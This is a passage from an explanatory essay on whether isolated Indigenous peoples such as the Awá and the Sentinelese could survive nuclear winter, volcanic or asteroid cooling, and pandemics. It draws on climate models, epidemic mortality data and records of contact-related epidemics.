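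The link to forest loss is an inference. Sarah Shenker of Survival International told Oropeza that felling trees dries out the forest, dry forest burns more easily, and the animals die in the fires or flee because they have no trees left. In 2002, an Awá man named To'o said that his people had once hunted many howler monkeys and deer, but that few remained because outsiders had cut down the forest. His account makes the explanation credible for the Awá in general, but it predates the encounter by 24 years and is not evidence of what this group had been eating in 2026. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, called habitat destruction only the likely cause. Rao also reported that members of the group kept appearing in the days that followed. This fits hunger better than curiosity, but the Awá may also have simply found an easy source of yams.

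If hunger did drive them out, that is evidence against the idea that isolated hunters can always rely on the forest for food. Heavily logged land surrounds Arariboia, so hunters who run out of game there have nowhere else to go. But the logging depends on a working economy. Guajajara patrols have closed 70 illegal roads in the territory, and a collapse that left loggers without fuel, spare parts and buyers might put the rest out of use. A halt in trade could therefore leave the Awá better fed, provided that hungry townspeople did not move into the forest in the loggers' place.

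### Cold and darkness

Large fires, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts can all cool the whole planet by lifting particles into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, where no rain washes them out. Burning cities would send up soot, which absorbs sunlight. A big eruption sends up sulphur dioxide, which turns into a haze of droplets that reflects sunlight and mostly settles out within a few years. An asteroid impact can send up soot, sulphur and dust. In each case, less sunlight reaches the ground, the surface cools, and rainfall declines because cooler seas evaporate less water.

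*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The Earth's average surface temperature was seven to eight degrees Celsius lower for several years and still four degrees lower after a decade. Rainfall fell by about 45 percent worldwide, with the largest losses in the tropical rain belt and the monsoon regions. The interiors of North America and Eurasia cooled far more than the average. With a third as much soot, the effects were roughly half as large.

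The amount of soot is the most disputed number in this research. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) modelled in detail the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate for long. The study assumes a smaller war and less flammable ground than some other researchers do, but it is still a good reason to treat the 150-million-tonne case as a severe scenario rather than a forecast.

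The model used in 2007 divides the world into cells about 500 kilometres across. One cell could hold several isolated territories in the Amazon, and North Sentinel is far too small to appear. A rough estimate for each place is still possible. The western Amazon averages about 25 degrees over the year, and cooling by the global average of seven to eight degrees would bring it down to 17 or 18. Farmers in the Andes near the equator grow manioc up to altitudes of about 2,000 metres, where the average is around 17 degrees, but it grows slowly there. Less sunlight would slow it further, and a single frost would kill the leaves and stems. Cold air from the south already reaches Acre several times in most winters and can lower the temperature to about ten degrees for a few days. If the climate were seven degrees cooler, these cold spells could bring frost.

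Plantains would probably fail before manioc because they almost stop growing at around 15°C. This puts the isolated Yanomami at greater risk than the Pano speakers. Less rain should be less of a problem for manioc, which tolerates drought well. Acre receives roughly 2,000 millimetres of rain a year, and half of that is enough for the crop. But it may not be enough for the rainforest around the gardens, which would burn more easily.

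The outlook for game and fish is more speculative. Monkeys, peccaries and many Amazonian fish eat fruit and seeds, and the fish reach much of this food when rivers flood the forest. With less light and warmth, trees would bear less fruit, and weaker rains would mean smaller floods. Hunters might do well for some months because hungry animals would be easier to catch, but they might then do badly for years. A group that lives entirely by hunting would have no crops to fall back on, though it could move and would have fewer people to feed per square kilometre.

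The sea loses heat slowly, so the Andamans and the coasts of New Guinea should cool less than the middle of a continent. *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (Scherrer et al., 2020) estimates that the mass of fish in the world's oceans would fall by about 18 percent after the 150-million-tonne war, and the catch by about 29 percent. These global averages cannot be applied directly to one reef, but they are far milder than the losses expected for crops. For the Sentinelese, fresh water may be a tighter limit than fish. North Sentinel depends on local rain, mostly from the monsoon, and the model shows some of the deepest declines in rainfall in monsoon regions.

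New Guinea has mountains over 4,000 metres high, and its people have some experience of cold. In 1997, drought and frost destroyed gardens across the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and many families walked down to relatives at lower altitudes until they could plant again. Isolated groups in the lowlands of West Papua would start from a warmer climate. They may also have sago, a palm that builds up starch in its trunk for ten years or more, so mature palms would still hold food made before the sky darkened.

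Isolated peoples would have no advantage over anyone else after an asteroid impact as large as the one 66 million years ago. Brugger, Feulner and Petri (2017), in *Baby, it's cold outside*, calculated that the average temperature in the tropics fell from 27°C to 5°C, and that the world took more than 30 years to recover. Manioc, plantain and sago would not grow at 5°C, and most of the forest would die, along with its animals. People with tinned food would outlive isolated peoples. Impacts of this size are extremely rare, however, and smaller asteroids would cause a shorter and milder winter.

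### What Toba can and cannot show

About 74,000 years ago the volcano Toba, on Sumatra, produced the largest eruption of the past two million years. Its ash fell across India and as far away as East Africa. People then had stone tools, no crops and no outside help, yet some survived. Beckstead cited this precedent in arguing that isolated peoples would probably survive a darkened sky.

How good a precedent the Toba eruption is depends on how bad it was. The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed in 1998 that a volcanic winter after Toba had killed most of humanity and left perhaps 10,000 people or fewer. If he was right, people survived an extreme disaster, but only barely. Later evidence from Africa points to a milder event. *Ash from the Toba supereruption in Lake Malawi shows no volcanic winter in East Africa* (Lane, Chorn and Johnson, 2013) reports Toba's ash in the lake bed without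 signs of marked cooling in the layers just above it. *Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago* (Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports the ash at a coastal site where people kept living after the eruption, apparently in greater numbers than before.

*Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption* (Black et al., 2021) suggests how a huge eruption could have left little trace in these records. In its simulations, parts of the Northern Hemisphere cooled by up to 10°C, while cooling in the Southern Hemisphere was unlikely to exceed 4°C. Most of the Amazon's isolated groups live south of the equator. Cooling of 4°C would leave Acre at about 21°C, which is cool for manioc but well within its range. The Andamans are in the Northern Hemisphere and only about 1,200 kilometres from Toba, so the Sentinelese would be among the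 worst placed people on Earth if it erupted again on that scale.

The argument from ancestors is also weak because it is based only on the lineages that survived. The species could survive even if nine out of ten local groups died. People 74,000 years ago lived across Africa and much of southern Asia, and a band that ran out of food in one valley could try the next valley or the coast. Many of today's isolated groups have less room to move because ranches, roads and towns surround them. The Sentinelese live on an island, and the canoes outsiders have seen them use are suited to the lagoon, not the open ocean.

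Survival International suggests that isolated peoples carry knowledge of past upheavals in climate, but that knowledge is unlikely to cover a sudden fall of seven degrees. No oral tradition is known to go back 74,000 years, and groups such as the Mashco Piro have lived in their present way for little more than a century. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, describes how members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic while Inuit lived well nearby because they knew how to hunt there. The example usually favours people with local knowledge, but after such a fall the residents of an Amazonian forest would also face unfamiliar conditions, with skills they had learned in a warmer climate.

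### Food stores and hungry neighbours

Rodriguez thinks it very unlikely that a nuclear winter would kill everyone, even if 90 percent of the population died. This is largely because survivors would have what she calls a grace period, when they could live for one to ten years on the food left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm and fish. She expects the worst of the climate effects to last a decade at most. Isolated groups already have the skills that other survivors would need to learn, but they don't have warehouses of food to live on.

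Groups that grow manioc have some food in reserve, because they can leave the roots in the ground for a year or two after they ripen and dig them up as needed. If half of a hectare cleared for nine people holds ripe roots at ten tonnes per hectare, a common yield without fertiliser, it contains about four tonnes of edible manioc, or 6.4 million kilocalories. Nine people who each eat 2,000 kilocalories a day need 6.6 million a year, so the garden would last them about a year with no new growth. Game, fish and slow regrowth would stretch it further. This could carry a group through the worst of a volcanic winter, but hardly through a decade of soot. The Mashco Piro and the Awá have no such reserve, so from the first week they would depend on what they could catch.

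Other survivors could be as great a threat as the cold. Rodriguez expects hoarding and violent conflict over supplies. Iquitos, in the Peruvian Amazon, has several hundred thousand inhabitants, and Port Blair, east of North Sentinel, has more than 100,000. When their food ran out, some of these people would hunt and fish with guns, nets and motorboats while they had ammunition and fuel. The most remote groups would be safest from them. Groups in small forests near farms and roads would have to share their game with far more people when it was scarcest.

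### The Sentinelese after the tsunami

The Sentinelese are the best test of how a people on a small, closed territory copes with a sudden shock. The December 2004 earthquake, the strongest ever recorded in Asia, sent waves of up to 15 metres into parts of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands within about 15 minutes. Survival International reports that the vast majority of the Sentinelese, the Shompen and the Ang (whom outsiders call the Jarawa) survived.

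Luck played a part, since most of the Ang and the Shompen were inland at that time of year. Anvita Abbi, a linguist who studies the Andamanese languages, gives more credit to knowledge. She notes that Great Andamanese has six terms for distance from the seashore, and says that the islanders recognized the danger from the churning sea and ran to safety. Her explanation is plausible for the peoples whose languages she could study. Applying it to the Sentinelese is a guess, because no outsider understands their language or saw what they did that morning.

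The earthquake also raised North Sentinel by a metre or more and left parts of the surrounding reef above the water, where the coral died. The Sentinelese lost some of the shallow fishing ground they depended on, and they could not move to another island. In later years, people who observed them from a distance described them as strong and healthy, with many children and pregnant women. They evidently found enough to eat, perhaps because the rest of the reef, the new shoreline and the forest made up for the loss. However, the earthquake had not changed the climate, so the forest was still growing and the sea was as warm as before.

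## Why has contact with outsiders killed so many of them?

Measles, influenza and similar diseases cannot persist in small groups, so their members grow up without immunity to them. When such a disease arrives, most of the group falls ill at once, and few people are well enough to fetch food or nurse the sick. In 117 recorded epidemics among Amazonian peoples, an average of 25 percent of the population died per year. Successive epidemics, often combined with violence and the loss of land, have reduced many peoples by more than 80 percent. Carers have kept deaths close to zero in a few small groups by staying with them and treating them, but a global catastrophe would probably cut off the medicines needed for this.

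### How a small group loses its immunity

Anyone who survives measles is immune for life, so the virus needs a steady supply of people who have never had it. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett used records from 19 towns in England and Wales to show how this supply depends on population. In cities of more than 250,000 people, measles was always present. In towns of about 10,000 to 250,000, it came in regular waves and disappeared between them. In smaller places it appeared only when someone brought it from outside, and it soon died out. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) uses Bartlett's work to explain why epidemics among isolated peoples are rare but severe.

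Births account for much of the difference. Measles takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next. In that time, a city of 250,000 with 16 births a year per thousand people gains about 150 babies. A village of 180 with three times that birth rate gains about nine babies in a whole year, so the virus runs out of people to infect. The epidemiologist Francis Black compared 19 island populations in the 1960s and found that crowding and links to the outside world also helped measles persist.

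People who survive a disease do not pass their immunity on to their children, apart from antibodies that protect a baby for some months. If measles is absent for a lifetime and then returns, almost nobody in the population has had it, and it causes a virgin-soil epidemic. The Barí of Colombia and Venezuela isolated themselves from 1818 to 1960, according to *History of the measles epidemics in Colombia*. They then resumed peaceful relations with outsiders, and the Venezuelan Barí had their first measles epidemic by 1962.

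In the 1960s, researchers tested blood samples from the Tiriyó of northern Brazil and found that, in general, they had never been exposed to measles. *An Unusual and Fast Disappearing Opportunity* covers the history of this research.

A measles epidemic on the Pacific island of Rotuma in 1911 suggests how much earlier exposure to a disease protects people. Most islanders had never known measles there, but the late paramount chief had remembered an outbreak from his boyhood. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913) reports 489 deaths on an island of 1,973 inhabitants, 326 of them from measles. Young children and adults aged 20 to 25 died most often, while comparatively few people over 45 died. Many of the older people had probably caught measles in that earlier outbreak and were still immune. They came from the same families as the young adults who died, so an inherited weakness would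 not explain the difference.

How much of an unprotected group falls ill depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If people mix evenly, the share who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies this equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

*Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) uses R₀ values of 1.5, 3.5 and 15 to represent diseases that could have reached the islands then. With these values, the equation puts the share of people infected at 58 percent, 97 percent and practically 100 percent. Measles is near the top of the range. In a village of 180, one person with measles could infect about 15 others, who could then infect everyone else within about a month of the first case. People in scattered camps mix less evenly than people in a longhouse, so measles would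 spread more slowly among them and might miss some.

Some introduced diseases do not fit this account. Tuberculosis bacteria and some malaria parasites can stay in a person's body for years, so once they arrive, they can persist in a small group and remain a danger after the first outbreak.

### When everyone is ill at once

In a virgin-soil epidemic, when a disease reaches a population with no previous exposure to it, adults fall ill along with the children. Measles tends to be more severe in adults, and few are left to nurse the sick, as adults who had measles in childhood can do elsewhere. On isolated Pacific islands, measles killed up to a quarter of the population, including healthy young adults. Penman and colleagues attribute part of the danger to the shortage of people who could care for the sick. Some patients die of thirst, hunger or cold, or of bacterial pneumonia that sets in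 after the virus has damaged their lungs. Others could prevent many of these deaths if they were well enough to carry water and keep a fire going.

Alex Tinyú, a Nukak man from Colombia, was a child when settlers entered his people's territory in the late 1980s. He told Survival International that entire families disappeared in a flu epidemic. Some children who had lost their parents and grandparents starved, and jaguars ate others. Fleeing can also do harm. Bina Matis, from Brazil, described how people caught illnesses at a government camp, rushed back into the forest, bathed in the river and then got pneumonia.

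Outsiders have sometimes made epidemics worse by gathering people in one place. The Hitnü of Colombia lived in small, dispersed settlements until about 1962, when a rancher built houses for them near his own and about 300 of them moved in. Measles broke out there in 1964 and killed at least 100 people, according to *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)* (Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025). The survivors burned the village and returned to the forest. Seventeen years later, an ethnographer recorded remarkably few Hitnü over 20.

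In one Hitnü account, the epidemic began after a group of white men murdered a respected shaman. In another, a Hitnü leader caused it out of envy, after others came to share the gifts that settlers had given him. Both accounts connect the disease with the settlers, who were also the most likely source of the virus.

### Genes or lack of exposure?

Some researchers suspect that Indigenous Americans also inherited weaker defences against these diseases. Their ancestors came from a small founding population, and as people moved south, small groups repeatedly split off to found new populations. Each group carried only some of the genetic variants of the people it left, so genetic diversity is low, especially in the Amazon.

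Low diversity could matter most in the HLA genes. Cells use the proteins made from these genes to display fragments of a germ on their surface, where the immune system can recognise them. A person with two different versions of an HLA gene can generally display more kinds of fragment than a person with two identical copies. If everyone in a village has similar versions, a virus that escapes recognition in one person may also escape it in the next. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Indigenous Americans have especially low diversity in HLA genes and in the KIR genes that work with them. A related argument is that measles and smallpox killed the most susceptible people in Europe and Asia over many centuries and left a more resistant population, while the Americas had no such selection.

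There is little direct evidence that these genetic differences caused more deaths. Walker and colleagues see suggestive evidence of a link between tuberculosis and gene variants common among the Aché of Paraguay, but they also cite several studies in which Amazonian people appeared to respond normally to measles and to vaccines. European history also counts against the selection argument, because measles and smallpox kept killing Europeans until vaccination, with an estimated mortality of 30 percent, despite the diseases' long history there. Collen and colleagues find it hard to tell whether immune genes in the Americas have changed since colonisation because of disease or by chance.

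The Pacific is a useful test because deaths there fell within a few generations, probably too quickly for genetic change to be the main reason. Penman and colleagues simulated three new diseases arriving in a community of 1,000 people with no immunity. They looked for results in which at least 20 percent of the population died within three months at the start, but no more than 5 percent did so when the diseases returned 15 years later. Such results appeared even when nobody in the model had genetic resistance, and under a wider range of conditions if a disease also became less deadly as more people became immune. A disease could become less deadly in this way because most new patients would be children, who get milder measles. The model shows that the historical pattern can be explained without genes, though it does not rule out a role for them.

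Lack of exposure is therefore the better supported explanation, though hunger, crowding and social breakdown added to the deaths. Genes may have made some epidemics worse, but nobody has measured by how much. The distinction matters because a vaccine can make up for a lack of exposure.

### What 117 epidemics show

Walker and colleagues gathered records of 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies in and around the Amazon between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. The median death rate was 18 percent of the population per year, equivalent to 32 deaths in a group of 180. The mean was 25 percent, and rates for individual epidemics ranged from less than 1 percent to 97 percent.

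Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for about three quarters of the outbreaks with a known cause. Their average mortality was 24, 28 and 27 percent respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Twenty-seven epidemics have no specific disease on record. Only three outbreaks clearly reached several societies, all of them in Brazil's Upper Xingu, where many groups had made contact within a short time and some had moved closer together.

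Epidemics became less deadly as the decades passed. Separately, they became less deadly the longer a people had been in sustained peaceful contact with outsiders. Leaving aside an adjustment for each society, the fitted model is:

ln(mortality) = −1.422 − 0.031 × (years since contact) − 0.016 × (calendar year − 1963)

The model gives a mortality of 24 percent for a people making contact in 1963 and 10 percent for one making contact in 2015. At a fixed date, expected mortality is half as high for a people that has been in contact 22 years longer. Among peoples at the same stage of contact, it halves about every 43 calendar years. Epidemics also became less frequent over time, with an average gap of about seven years between them. But each trend on its own explained only about 19 percent of the variation in mortality, so the model poorly predicts what would happen to any one group.

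The prediction for recent contacts is especially uncertain because only four of the 117 epidemics date from 2000 or later. All four killed less than 5 percent of the population, but two were outbreaks of hepatitis, probably type A, which is seldom fatal. Walker and colleagues doubt that reporting bias explains the low figures, since recent outbreaks should be better documented than old ones. But better documentation could create part of the trend, because observers now record mild outbreaks that nobody would have recorded in 1900.

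Other gaps probably make the toll look too low. The dataset leaves out some poorly documented missionary contacts that led to many deaths, including those with the Zo'é of Brazil in 1982 and a group of Ayoreo in 2008. It also cannot include peoples that died out before anyone wrote about them. The median epidemic struck eight years after contact, so the mean of 25 percent does not estimate mortality at first contact.

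### Where the figure of 80 percent comes from

Survival International states that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. That is more than three times the average in the 2015 study, but Walker and colleagues counted deaths in single epidemics, while the 80 percent figure covers a people's whole decline, which may include several epidemics and other causes of death.

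If a village of 180 people loses 25 percent of its population in each epidemic, 135 people remain after the first, 101 after the second and 76 after the third, a total loss of 58 percent. After six there would be 32 people, a loss of 82 percent. This calculation ignores births and assumes that epidemics do not become milder. For a village that made contact in 1963 and had epidemics seven years apart, the 2015 model predicts losses of 24, 17 and 12 percent, which would leave about 100 of the 180 people after the third. The worst declines are therefore likely when epidemics come in quick succession, before the survivors can have many children.

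Recorded epidemics show the same difference between a single outbreak and a series. A measles epidemic in 1968 killed between 18.7 and 25 percent of the Yanomami, according to *History of the measles epidemics in Colombia*. Repeated measles outbreaks between 1960 and 1966 killed about 70 percent of the Barí. *Emerging infectious diseases and the depopulation of French Polynesia* (Martin and Combes, 1996) reports that tuberculosis, typhoid, influenza and smallpox killed about 80 percent of the population of the Marquesas Islands, in the Pacific, over some 70 years.

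Some peoples in Brazil declined much faster. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* (Da Silva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Nambikwara lost 90 percent of their population in eight years and the Panará lost 82.4 percent, also in eight years. The Munduruku lost 93 percent, but over 81 years. In 1969 an official expedition to the Tapayuna included a journalist with influenza. The Tapayuna had numbered 1,220 in 1960, and twenty years later 40 were left.

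Survival International's figure comes from *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014), a study of population records for 238 contacted societies in Brazil. In three out of four cases where the records captured a decline around the time of contact, the decline exceeded 80 percent. The study does not attribute all of this to disease, and much of the loss came before peaceful contact began. Estimates for 22 populations, made an average of 45 years before contact, were on average 5.5 times the population at contact. A separate set of 24 populations lost an average of 43 percent after contact, before most began to recover. If both averages applied to a people of 1,000, about 180 would be alive at contact and 104 at the lowest point.

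The claim that contact kills 80 percent is therefore too simple. Many people died while their group was still avoiding or fighting outsiders. During that time, germs could arrive through neighbours or raids, and gunmen and slavers also killed people or drove them off their land. The figure is also too low in one respect, because Hamilton and colleagues could study only the societies that survived, and they estimate that about three quarters of Brazil's societies did not.

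The Great Andamanese, whose islands are close to North Sentinel, suffered one of the most extreme collapses. Survival International puts their population at almost 7,000 when the British colonised the Andaman Islands in the 1850s. Violence and epidemics of measles, influenza and syphilis followed. The 1901 census of India counted about 625 Great Andamanese. Around 50 are alive today, over 99 percent fewer than in the 1850s, though the percentage is approximate because nobody had counted them before colonisation.

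A fall of that size would have taken 17 epidemics that each killed a quarter of the population, with no births in between. Low fertility probably contributed, since syphilis causes miscarriages and stillbirths. Elsewhere in the islands, the Onge lost 85 percent of their population to disease and colonial violence, and the Jangil died out. The Sentinelese drove visitors away and still live on their island. Their hostility may well have saved them, although their small island was also less useful to the British.

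### Carers who stayed and carers who left

The best results come from two small groups of Aché in Paraguay, described by Walker and colleagues. After a band of 25 Northern Aché made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when respiratory infections turned into pneumonia, and one person died. In 1979 a missionary family made contact with 35 Aché at Puerto Barra and stayed with them, and nobody died of a contact-related disease. At the 2015 model's estimate of about 19 percent mortality for contact in 1978, 11 of these 60 people would have died. At another Aché community, Catholic missionaries had provided care for a year when they went on holiday in 1975, and many people died while they were away.

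The Yora of Peru, also known as the Nahua, fared much worse. In June 1984 four Yora men visited the river town of Sepahua, where many residents had colds, and some of the visitors began to cough. A doctor advised them to rest and hunt for at least ten days before going home, to avoid infecting their relatives, but they went straight back. *Dilemas que se presentan en los primeros contactos con un grupo étnico* (Dagget, 1991) reports that in August a medical team found up to 25 people lying in one place, some unconscious and others too weak to look for food or firewood. They had pneumonia, complicated by malaria and parasites.

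The team treated 180 to 200 people, about 130 of them seriously ill, and visited its patients three times a day. Light aircraft dropped medicine and food, and new staff replaced exhausted ones every two or three weeks. Some patients still died, and up to 25 more people reportedly died nearby, where the team could not treat them. Food ran short because the Yora were too ill to harvest their gardens, and by November some were clearly malnourished.

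Walker and colleagues write that missionaries gave the Yora excellent care for up to six months, then went on leave, and that dozens of people died within a few weeks. Dagget's article, which gives the missionary organisation's version, does not mention this gap in care. The claim draws on the personal experience of Kim Hill, one of the study's three authors. But according to *Population and dry-season subsistence strategies of the recently contacted Yora of Peru* (Hill and Kaplan, 1989), the Yora made peaceful contact in 1984 and Hill visited in 1986, so he may not have seen these deaths himself.

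The total number of deaths is also uncertain. Survival International's *Loggers poised to overrun uncontacted Indians* gives 50 to 100. The anthropologist Beatriz Huertas, cited by ABC News (2020), found that influenza and whooping cough killed more than half of the Nahua in the years after contact. These figures may cover different periods. Medical care was still limited two decades later. *Demographic and health attributes of the Nahua, initial contact population* (Culqui, Ayuso-Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) describes a village of 314 Nahua, eight hours by boat from the nearest health centre. The village had unusually few people aged 20 to 24, who would have been infants around the time of the epidemic.

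Careful preparation does not always prevent deaths. Sydney Possuelo of FUNAI organised the 1981 contact with the Arara of Brazil with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, determined that nobody would die, but people still did. Survival International concludes that medical advances have done little to reduce the harm of contact. The Aché cases suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic, but Walker and colleagues chose them as success stories, and it is much easier to watch over 25 or 35 people than 200 spread through a forest.

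### If the medicine ran out

Walker and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall in mortality came from medical care and how much from growing immunity. The difference matters for isolated groups because they have had no chance to build up that immunity. Their better prospects of surviving contact today depend on vaccines, antibiotics and people who can deliver them, whereas a contacted people would keep its existing immunity even if every clinic closed. Isolated groups also benefit from vaccination elsewhere, since a logger or health worker vaccinated against measles is unlikely to carry the virus into the forest.

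A global catastrophe that stopped drug factories and transport would remove most of this protection within a few years. If hungry survivors then moved into the forest, mortality among the groups they met would be closer to the 24 percent of 1963 than to the 10 percent predicted for 2015. It could be even higher, because some groups in the 1960s received antibiotics and help from missionaries.

Measles might disappear after a severe collapse. By Bartlett's thresholds, it would die out if survivors lived in scattered communities of a few thousand people with little travel between them. Influenza could still return from birds and pigs, and tuberculosis and malaria can persist in small populations, so isolated groups would have reason to keep avoiding outsiders.

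## Would a worldwide pandemic reach every group?

A worldwide pandemic would probably miss at least one isolated group, though the people it missed might be too few to continue the species. Isolation makes an infection less likely to arrive, but more likely to kill many people if it does. COVID-19 spread within months to contacted villages deep in the Amazon, including those of the Waorani of Ecuador, who have some contact with isolated neighbours. Nobody knows whether it spread from those villages to isolated groups.

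Suppose a disease is certain to reach a city, where it kills 10 percent of the people. It has an even chance of reaching an isolated group, where it would kill 40 percent. On average the group loses 20 percent of its members, twice the city's share, but half the time it loses nobody. That chance of escape matters more for the survival of the species than the average loss does, because a disease cannot kill everyone if it never reaches some groups.

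A new disease should cause a smaller difference in death rates between isolated groups and city populations than measles does, since neither would be immune. An isolated group would still have no hospital or vaccine, and its members might all fall ill at once. A traveller who brought the new disease could also bring influenza or another old disease.

### How an infection could get in

The most regular route for a virus into an isolated group is probably through its Indigenous neighbours. Contacted villagers in the Amazon travel to regional centres for health care and trade, which may have raised their exposure to COVID-19, according to *The challenges of COVID-19 in the Brazilian Amazonian communities*. Some of their villages are close to isolated groups. In Acre the smallest distance is 13 kilometres, and isolated people travel furthest in the dry season, when they sometimes take tools from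 their neighbours or exchange shots with them.

One meeting can expose a large share of an isolated people to disease. About 20 Awá came to Tawari in November 2026, and Survival International had earlier estimated the whole uncontacted Awá population at around 100, as ABC News reported. The government correctly pointed out that a brief encounter does not mean a group has given up its isolation, but even a brief encounter is long enough to pass on a virus.

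Diseases are already circulating in villages like these. Mongabay's *A health crisis for Peru’s recently contacted people brings planetary health* (2026) reports that a journalist who visited the Matsés of Peru found them suffering from an epidemic of malaria and hepatitis B. In 2012 a Matsés man, Salomon Dunu, told Survival International that there were uncontacted people who moved from place to place and fled at the sight of a white person. They would have less reason to flee from a Matsés hunter, who could carry either disease.

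Other outsiders include loggers, miners, drug traffickers and missionaries. Survival International reports that logging threatens at least 111 groups, or 64 percent of those whose risks it could assess. Mining threatens 41 percent, drug trafficking 32 percent and missionaries 16 percent, with many groups facing several of these threats at once. These percentages don't measure how often outsiders meet isolated people. Most loggers and traffickers don't want to meet them, but missionaries want to talk to them and stay, so a few missionaries could be a greater danger than a large logging camp.

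Large incursions by miners can be deadly. According to da Silva and colleagues, about 40,000 miners invaded Yanomami land in Brazil in the 1980s, and some 1,800 Yanomami, a fifth of the population, died between 1986 and 1990. More recently, Walker and colleagues found a gold mine 15 kilometres from the isolated Yanomami and cited reports that miners had killed some of this group.

Stolen or gifted goods are probably a weaker route of infection. Most respiratory viruses last for hours or days outside the body, so a machete that has lain on a path for a week is unlikely to infect anyone. Taking one from an occupied house is riskier, mainly because the people inside may be infectious.

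Animals can carry infections too. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, made up 13 percent of the disease records in Walker and colleagues' study of 117 Amazonian epidemics. Mosquitoes seldom fly more than a few kilometres, so malaria usually crosses long distances inside an infected person, and local mosquitoes then pass it on. Birds and wild mammals travel further, and exclusion zones don't stop them. But a disease that arrived this way would cause an epidemic only if it also spread well between people, and few animal diseases do.

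### An island with guards

A pandemic would have few routes to North Sentinel Island. The Sentinelese share the island with no other groups, loggers or miners, and anyone from outside must cross the sea to reach them. India declared the island a tribal reserve in 1956 and forbids anyone to come within five kilometres, according to The Express Tribune. Naval patrols watch the zone.

Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the archipelago's peoples for decades, says that trawlers and poachers still frequently enter the waters around its tribal reserves to take sharks, lobsters and turtles (Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026)). The Wave Andaman reports that some fishermen near North Sentinel cross the boundary by mistake, because nothing marks it at sea and many of them are unfamiliar with GPS.

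In March 2025 an American tourist, Mykhailo Polyakov, crossed about 35 kilometres of open sea in a motorised inflatable boat and landed on the island. It was his third attempt. He had first tried by kayak in October 2024, but hotel staff stopped him (CTV News, *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island*). Police arrested him about two days after the landing, too late to keep out any infection he might have carried. He had left a can of Coke and a coconut on the island as offerings (The Independent, *Two reasons this remote island is off-limits to all visitors*).

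Most encounters probably do not start an epidemic. Outsiders noticed no sign of one after the Indian officials' gift visits or John Allen Chau's landing, although they could easily have missed it from a boat.

Guarded islands have kept out a pandemic before. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports against influenza, and nobody there died of it. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. If a pandemic crippled the Indian navy, its patrols around North Sentinel would stop, but the sea would still separate the island from other people, and the islanders could still shoot arrows at anyone who tried to land.

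### From one society to the next

In principle, an infection could pass along a chain of neighbours to people who have never met an outsider. Walker and colleagues mapped outbreaks of the same disease in the same year to see how often this had happened in the Amazon. Only three outbreaks had clearly spread between societies. These were the influenza epidemic of 1948 and the measles epidemics of 1954 and 1965, which struck ten societies in the Upper Xingu. The other outbreaks appear to have stayed within one society each.

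This is probably because epidemics in small groups end quickly and groups rarely meet. Suppose an epidemic lasts six weeks in a contacted village, and isolated people meet the villagers at random times. If they meet about once a year, the chance of a meeting during those six weeks is about 11 percent. If they meet about once a month, it is 75 percent. A pandemic that kept returning would weaken this protection. With about one meeting a year, ten separate epidemics in the village would give a 68 percent chance of at least one meeting during an epidemic.

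The count of three is almost certainly too low. An infection that took more than a year to reach the next society would look like a separate outbreak, and some outbreaks were recorded without a named disease, so they can't be matched with others. Researchers also knew the Upper Xingu unusually well, so they were more likely to notice a chain of infection there than elsewhere. Most seriously, an isolated group that caught a disease from its neighbours and died out would not appear in the data.

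A pandemic would also expose isolated groups to infection from many sides at once. Recorded epidemics typically struck one people while most of its neighbours were healthy. In a pandemic, the villages, mining camps and river ports around a group could all have cases in the same season, so the infection would not need a long chain of transmission to reach it.

### COVID-19 among the neighbours

In 2020 COVID-19 spread to remote but contacted villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Between June and September, Henriquez-Trujillo, Ortiz-Prado and colleagues tested 769 people in 14 communities, many of which outsiders can reach only by boat or plane (*COVID-19 outbreaks among isolated Amazonian indigenous people, Ecuador*, 2021). They found outbreaks in 12 of the communities and no cases in the other two. Overall, 378 people (49 percent) tested positive, and in the worst affected communities the share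 was as high as 90 percent. An Indigenous organisation had called the team in because of outbreaks, so these villages may have had more cases than most.

The team recorded no deaths during its visits, though community leaders believed that COVID-19 might have caused some. Of the Waorani tested, 46 percent were infected. The Waorani have some contact with the Tagaeri and Taromenane, Ecuador's last uncontacted groups, and Waorani leaders sued the government partly to protect these relatives. A provincial court ordered the government to test for the virus and contain it in Waorani territory.

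Brazil's first confirmed COVID-19 case in an Indigenous person, a member of the Kokama people, dates from 25 March 2020. By 7 September, the country's main Indigenous organisation had counted 30,218 infections and 786 deaths across 156 peoples, according to da Silva and colleagues. In less than six months, the virus had reached about half of the 305 peoples in the 2010 census. The real numbers were probably higher, since *Under-Reporting of COVID-19 Cases Among Indigenous Peoples in Brazil* found that official figures missed many cases.

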